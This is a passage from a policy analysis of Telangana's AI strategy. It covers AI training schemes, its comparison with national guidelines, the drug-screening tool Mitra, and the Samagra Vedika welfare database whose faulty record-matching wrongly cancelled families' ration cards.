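By 2026 Telangana's politicians were talking about AI as both a threat to jobs and a source of them. On 19 June the chief minister, Revanth Reddy, warned students in Hyderabad of an "AI storm". *AI storm leaving millions of people unemployed* (Lasania, 2026) reports him as saying that the storm is already costing millions of people their jobs, while *AI Storm Will Hit Lakhs Of Jobseekers* (Dammala, 2026) reports him as saying that it "could" do so. Neither report attributes a figure for Telangana to him.

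Most of his remedies directed people toward other kinds of work. He encouraged the students to become doctors, civil servants, police officers and political leaders. He also pointed to blue-collar training, a new skills university, and German and Japanese lessons for young people who want jobs abroad.

In August, the IT minister, D Sridhar Babu, said that most of the technology workforce coded and needed new skills, and that "few people may be losing their jobs" if companies did not retrain them. He also said the state had gained 150,000 high-value technology jobs in two and a half years, according to ANI's *Telangana Upskills Workforce for AI Era* (2026). The report does not specify whether the 150,000 is net of jobs lost, or how many of the jobs went to new graduates.

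K T Rama Rao, who was IT minister when the 2020 scheme began and is now in opposition, was more optimistic in October. He urged young people to treat AI as an opportunity for innovation and employment rather than fear it, according to Webindia123's *KTR urges youth to embrace AI* (2026).

### The 2026 courses

So far the state has responded mainly by offering more courses through TASK. In September 2026 it announced Udaan, a programme with Dell for 5,500 students at 25 centres, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy's *‘ఉడాన్’తో ఉద్యోగాల దిశగా అడుగులు* (2026). On 2 November Sridhar Babu announced that TASK and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, will train 100,000 students in AI and cloud computing.

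The AWS plan is more ambitious than the 2020 scheme in both content and size. It covers data engineering, machine learning and generative AI, with separate courses for arts and commerce students, and gives students a year's free access to more than 900 online courses. It will also train college teachers. Andhrajyothy reports that the plan will run in 643 colleges and be free for students, colleges and the government. Free training is a change for TASK, whose first chief executive told Dubey that "we don't believe in giving anything free!"

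Students who take the global certification exams will get discount vouchers, but some will presumably still have to pay the rest of the fee. The state could therefore meet the minister's target of training 100,000 people while far fewer earn a qualification that employers recognise. Eligible students who finish will be invited to special job fairs, which is useful, but the target does not cover how many people are hired.

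Sridhar Babu's warning in August was about people already working as coders, but apart from the college teachers, the AWS plan is for students. An engineer of 35 whose job is disappearing needs something different, probably paid time to retrain and an employer willing to move them to other work. Sridhar Babu left much of that to the companies.

Introductory courses like those offered in 2020 look like a poor way to prepare people for jobs in this labour market. AI tools now write much of the code that software companies used to assign to new graduates, and TASK had promised investors a supply of those graduates. A company that needs fewer beginners has less reason to come to Hyderabad for its large pool of them. It may still come for experienced engineers, but a short course can't give students that experience.

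The case for the compulsory course is stronger because it was never mainly a job qualification. Mechanical and civil engineers will use AI in their own work, and a basic understanding of it should help them. JNTUH's present vice-chancellor, T. Kishen Kumar Reddy, gave similar advice in early December 2026, when he urged students worried about their prospects to look beyond computer science and combine core engineering with AI skills, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Look Beyond CSE and IT* (2026). To be useful to mechanical and civil engineering students, the course would need a newer syllabus and some practical work on problems from their own branch.

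Ranjan does not appear to have spoken publicly about people losing jobs to AI. His 2020 statement was about talent and investment, and in Gupta's report of the 2024 keynote he discusses the university course but not displaced workers. He left the IT department more than a year before the ministers' warnings, so it was no longer his job to answer them. But his case for mass training assumed that employers would want the people it trained, and he has not explained what a state should do if employers want fewer of them.

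## Regulation, ethics and the roles of state and central government

Ranjan's remarks on national AI policy mostly concern its similarity to Telangana's. In 2020 he spoke with NASSCOM at RAISE, a national AI summit. He said the state had prepared its AI framework "on the lines of" NITI Aayog's "AI for all", according to the central government's portal IndiaAI. Gupta reported that in July 2024 Ranjan said the IndiaAI Mission was close to Telangana's framework.

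These remarks suggest a sequence in which New Delhi sets a general direction, a state tries it, and the central government follows with something larger, though Ranjan did not put it that way. The idea is appealing because a mistake in Telangana affects fewer than 40 million people, and the rest of India can learn from it. But it only works if later policies draw on the earlier ones and someone measures how the earlier ones went.

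### Comparing the plans

Telangana's AI framework plausibly drew on the work of NITI Aayog, which published its national strategy in June 2018, two years before the state's framework. Four of Telangana's five focus areas were also national priorities. The fifth was law enforcement, in place of the national strategy's smart cities. NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) lists the Telangana government among the public bodies looking to deploy AI.

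The likeness to the IndiaAI Mission is looser:

| Part | Telangana's framework, 2020 | IndiaAI Mission, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Shared use of machines at universities and a national centre | More than 38,000 subsidised GPUs |
| Data | 192 datasets and a planned exchange | More than 9,500 datasets by February 2026 |
| Skills | At least 30,000 more AI workers by the end of 2022 | Support for 13,500 students |
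| Adoption | About four competitions a year to solve public problems | Funding for applications in areas such as health and farming |
| Startup money | A social-purpose fund, and grants of up to 1 million rupees | Finance, including help to expand abroad |
| Ethics | An advisory group and guidelines | Research projects on subjects such as bias and deepfakes |
| Research | Grants and fellowships | Fellowships, but no separate part |
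| Foundation models | None | Support for 12 companies and other organisations |

Ranjan was right that the two plans are similar. But almost any government's AI plan would include data, computing and training, and both plans came after NITI Aayog's, so the overlap is weak evidence that the central government learned from Telangana. Telangana also seems to have been influenced by the central government to some extent. Six months after the national cabinet approved the mission, the Government of Telangana added Telugu language models to its own plans. It also described its new advisory council as the "NITI Aayog for AI in Telangana".

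There is better evidence that Telangana influenced another regional government. Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a policy brief from the Indian Institute of Science, lists the five pillars of Jammu and Kashmir's 2023 AI framework. Four have almost the same names as Telangana's, including the unusual abbreviation HPAIC, for high-performance AI computing. Telangana had published few results by 2023, so Jammu and Kashmir probably copied its plan before there was much evidence that it worked.

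### His position on rules

Ranjan does not appear to have said publicly whether India should have an AI law, or what such a law should prohibit. The closest remark is from May 2021, when he told an audience at the Indian School of Business that the state's framework included "setting standards of ethics in using data", in Telangana Today's paraphrase. His foreword to the 2024 strategy is about local talent, local datasets and efficiency, and doesn't mention ethics or risk.

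The remaining evidence of his views is the policies his department wrote, which are an imperfect guide because ministers approved them. The ethics pillar of the 2020 framework relied mainly on advice. The Government of Telangana promised an ethics group, led by academics, that would write guidelines for each sector on matters such as bias, privacy and safety. The firmest duties fell on companies that used the state's data. They would have to report how they had used it, and their employees would have to take a course in data ethics.

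The government was vaguer about its own conduct. Its purchasing guidelines "may include" encouraging AI whose decisions people can understand. But officials who used an AI system would need to be trained in its limits and know when a human must review a decision with legal effects. This rule is sensible, and important for the welfare system described below.

The framework also gave AI companies the state's usual concessions for IT firms. Inspectors would not make routine visits under the Factories Act, the Minimum Wages Act and several other labour laws, though they could still act on complaints. The companies would certify their own compliance. These concessions were meant to attract investors and have little to do with the dangers of AI, but they show how far the state was willing to rely on companies' own assurances.

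Ethics is no longer a pillar in the 2024 strategy. It is one of six tasks for the advisory council, and the strategy also promises guidelines on fairness and school lessons on bias and deepfakes. The company reports and the rule on human review are missing. The state may still consider them in force, but a department reading only the newer document would not know about them.

### The Responsible AI Working Committee

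Ranjan's most direct involvement in AI ethics was as chairman of Telangana's Responsible AI Working Committee. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, a page from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, describes its members as people from industry, research, government, software development and civil society. One is Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the institute's department of data science and AI. The committee has four aims:

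- to help the government adopt AI ethically
- to raise awareness of legal norms and encourage compliance with them
- to develop principles, frameworks and tools for responsible AI
- to explore uses of AI that benefit society

CeRAI gives no date for the committee and no full list of members. The committee does not seem to have published any guidelines or reviews of particular systems, and it is unclear whether it still meets or who has chaired it since Ranjan left the IT department.

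If this is the ethics group promised in 2020, the state made an important change, because academics were supposed to lead it. An official whose job is to promote AI can make sure departments read the committee's advice, but he is badly placed to tell one of them to switch a system off. In Karnataka, Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chairs a similar committee set up in 2026, and the state's IT secretary is co-chair, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka govt's committee on responsible AI will develop guiding framework*. Having a chairman from the software industry makes that committee more independent of the government, but not of the industry.

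Ravindran connects Telangana's committee with national policy. He chaired a sub-committee on AI governance guidelines that MeitY formed in November 2023, and he attended the launch of the finished guidelines two years later (Press Information Bureau, 2025). He may have taken ideas from one committee to the other, but there is no public record of it.

### The national guidelines

Since November 2025, the central government's position has been that existing laws and voluntary codes come first. One of the seven principles in its AI governance guidelines is "innovation over restraint", which means that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal. According to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government is to start by looking for gaps in the law and promoting voluntary codes. Later it would amend existing laws where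 necessary and build a database of AI incidents. New laws for emerging risks would come in the long term.

S. Krishnan, the top official at MeitY, said in December 2025 that he was inclined to avoid a new law or regulation "unless you absolutely have to", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*. He added that the government would act if AI caused harm.

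The official summary acknowledges the weaknesses of this approach. Voluntary codes can't be enforced, it is unclear who is liable when a system fails, and users often have no effective way to complain. The drafting committee wanted human oversight in sensitive sectors and compulsory complaint procedures, but the guidelines are not binding, so for now these are recommendations. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) notes that the guidelines don't require anyone to disclose a system or assess its effects before using it. A bill that would require ethical reviews and bias audits has not become law.

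Telangana's policies under Ranjan use advisory guidelines and self-certification, which fit this approach well. Judging from his department's documents, he would probably have few objections to it.

At the India-AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, the chief minister, Revanth Reddy, proposed a body in Hyderabad through which central and state governments would coordinate their response to AI as it develops. He also wanted a national AI ministry that would draft laws against misuse, and a National AI Council modelled on the GST Council, according to NewsMeter's *India cannot afford to miss the AI revolution* (2026). In the GST Council, central and state ministers jointly recommend the rates of a national sales tax. The central government has a third of the votes and a decision needs three-quarters, so neither the central government nor the states can pass one alone.

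A council like that would give the states a say in national rules. But the GST Council's members stay involved because it sets a tax that affects their revenue, and an AI council would need equally concrete decisions to make. Reddy made these proposals while Ranjan was running Hyderabad's urban development, and Ranjan does not appear to have commented on them.

### Promotion and binding rules

The case for letting states lead on promoting AI is strong because they are closest to the people and industries that would use it. Nandi cites an estimate that three-quarters of companies succeed with AI pilots but fewer than a fifth get them into full use. Startups in a regional hub are close to customers, suppliers and skilled workers, which should help them move from pilots to full use. A state that wants such a hub has good reason to be careful with regulation, since a startup that dislikes Hyderabad's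 rules can move to Bengaluru.

This argument is about companies, and it is much weaker when the state itself uses AI on its residents. A widow whose food ration depends on a state database can't switch to another government. She may never learn that software played a part in the decision, and she has no contract to enforce. In July 2025, a national food programme for mothers and young children introduced face recognition. Global Voices reported that by the end of the year, almost half the people entitled to food had not received it because the system could not recognise them.

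A state could therefore promote AI companies and regulate them lightly while still setting binding rules for its own departments. For most purposes, it could do this through an order to its officials, without waiting for Parliament. Tamil Nadu took a step in this direction in the same year as Telangana's framework. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* (2020) recommends that officials evaluate AI systems on six points, including audits, legal responsibility, misuse and fairness. However, this recommendation is not a ban, and a scoring method is useful only if a bad score can stop a purchase.

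### Mitra

At the 2024 summit, Ranjan described Mitra, a drug-screening tool. A parent or teacher worried about a young person fills in a 39-point survey, and an algorithm estimates how likely the person is to become "a full-blown addict" and what kinds of help might be suitable. Ranjan called the initial results "very encouraging", according to Gupta, but the report gives no figures.

A tool that is 90 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 1,000 young people are at risk, and that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time both for them and for everyone else. It would correctly flag 72 of the 80 and miss 8. It would also wrongly flag 92 of the 920 who are not at risk. Of the 164 people flagged, 56 per cent would be false alarms.

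The result depends heavily on who takes the survey. If adults fill it in only when they have good reason to worry, perhaps 400 of the 1,000 would be at risk. The same tool would then flag 360 people correctly and 60 wrongly, so only one alarm in seven would be false. Mitra might therefore work tolerably well as Ranjan described it, but it could work badly if schools screened every pupil, a change an education department could make without altering the software.

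It is also too early to know whether the predictions are right, because Mitra predicts what will eventually happen to a teenager and Ranjan said the project had started "a few months ago". The encouraging results may have been about something else, such as how many surveys people completed or whether counsellors found them useful.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A private talk with a counsellor does little harm, and it may be worth having many of them to find one child who needs help. A note in a school file or a call to the police can do much more. The 2020 rule on human review may not cover Mitra, because a risk score has no legal effect by itself. For a tool like this, the state should at least decide who sees the score, how long it is kept, and how a family can challenge it. If it has done so for Mitra, it does not seem to have published its decisions.

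### Samagra Vedika

Samagra Vedika is much older than Mitra and has affected far more people. The Hyderabad police started using it in 2016 to build profiles of suspects. The state tried it on food rations the same year, and by 2018 was using it for most welfare schemes.

The system searches up to 30 government databases for records that belong to the same person, which is difficult because officials spell names and addresses in different ways. Amnesty International (2024) explains the general method, called entity resolution. The software cleans the records, groups possible matches, scores how similar each pair is, and combines the likely matches into a single profile. If the profile appears to include a car, for example, the system marks the family as ineligible for subsidised food.

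An incorrect data match can take away a family's food. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The system wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. The family lost access to rice at one rupee a kilogram, compared with a market price of about 40. Bee tracked down the car's real owner and officials admitted the error, but they then told her that her family's income was too high, which the reporters found to be false.

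Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika can't account for all of these decisions, since the count begins two years before the state adopted it. The central government also played a part. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to check all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central directive, The News Minute reported.

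By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 requests for a check, processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent of those processed. The government had earlier said that the system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors.

The two percentages measure different things. The 7.5 per cent covers only people who asked for a check, and those with a good case were more likely to ask, so the rate for all cancelled cards could be lower. It could also be higher, because many people may never have heard about the check, and officials may have repeated old mistakes when they did it. More than 90 per cent of the checks did not restore a card, which suggests that many cancellations were justified. But more than 15,000 households had lost subsidised food they were entitled to, some for years.

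In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found two women eligible for ration cards, but they had to wait until the state next issued them, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. South First reported in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) that two months after the ruling, the state was using the same technology to process new applications.

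Ranjan responded to the investigation on the government's behalf. He said that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika was "transparent and accountable". He dismissed the concerns as "misgivings". He said the state had bought the system through an open tender, and that several departments had tested it and found "very high levels of accuracy".

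Ranjan has a point about the old system, since an official who can refuse a ration card can also demand a bribe for one. His use of "transparent" is much harder to defend, because his own department refused to release the source code or the data formats, saying that the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over them. Amnesty International tried to audit the software but had to give up because it could not get access. Ranjan did not give the error rates the departments had found.

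Ranjan answered for the government as head of the IT department. The investigation does not report that he designed the system or ordered any cancellation, and his reply does not show that he did.

The case is a hard test for a light approach because Telangana already had some of the safeguards that such an approach relies on. Officials were still supposed to make physical checks and could overrule the software. But they had to supply reasons and evidence only when they overruled it, so agreeing was easier and safer. The state rejected Bismillah Bee's renewal in 2021, after the 2020 framework had called for training in when to apply human review. Existing law eventually produced a remedy, but it took six years and a petition by the activist SQ Masood.

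Samagra Vedika also weakens the case for trying policies in one state first. The central government's Economic Survey praised the system in 2019, and The Reporters' Collective's *Surveillance Nation* (2020) reported that Telangana had offered it to New Delhi. Amnesty lists Haryana, Karnataka, Jammu and Kashmir and even Tamil Nadu, which has an ethics policy, among the governments copying the model. All the praise and much of the copying came before anyone outside the government had measured the errors. According to the reporters' account for the Pulitzer Center, NITI Aayog eventually noted internally what had gone wrong.

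A few binding rules would have prevented much of the harm. They could have required the state to warn families before cancelling a card, visit those who objected, and keep supplying food until it had decided. Some ineligible families would have kept their rations for longer, but that harm is small compared with leaving a poor family without food. As the customer, the state could also have required access for auditors in the contract.

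Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad To Play Key Role As Test-Bed For India's 'Light-Touch' AI Rules* reports that, according to officials, a planned AI innovation hub in Telangana could test audits and complaint procedures under the national guidelines. Samagra Vedika would be a good system to start with.
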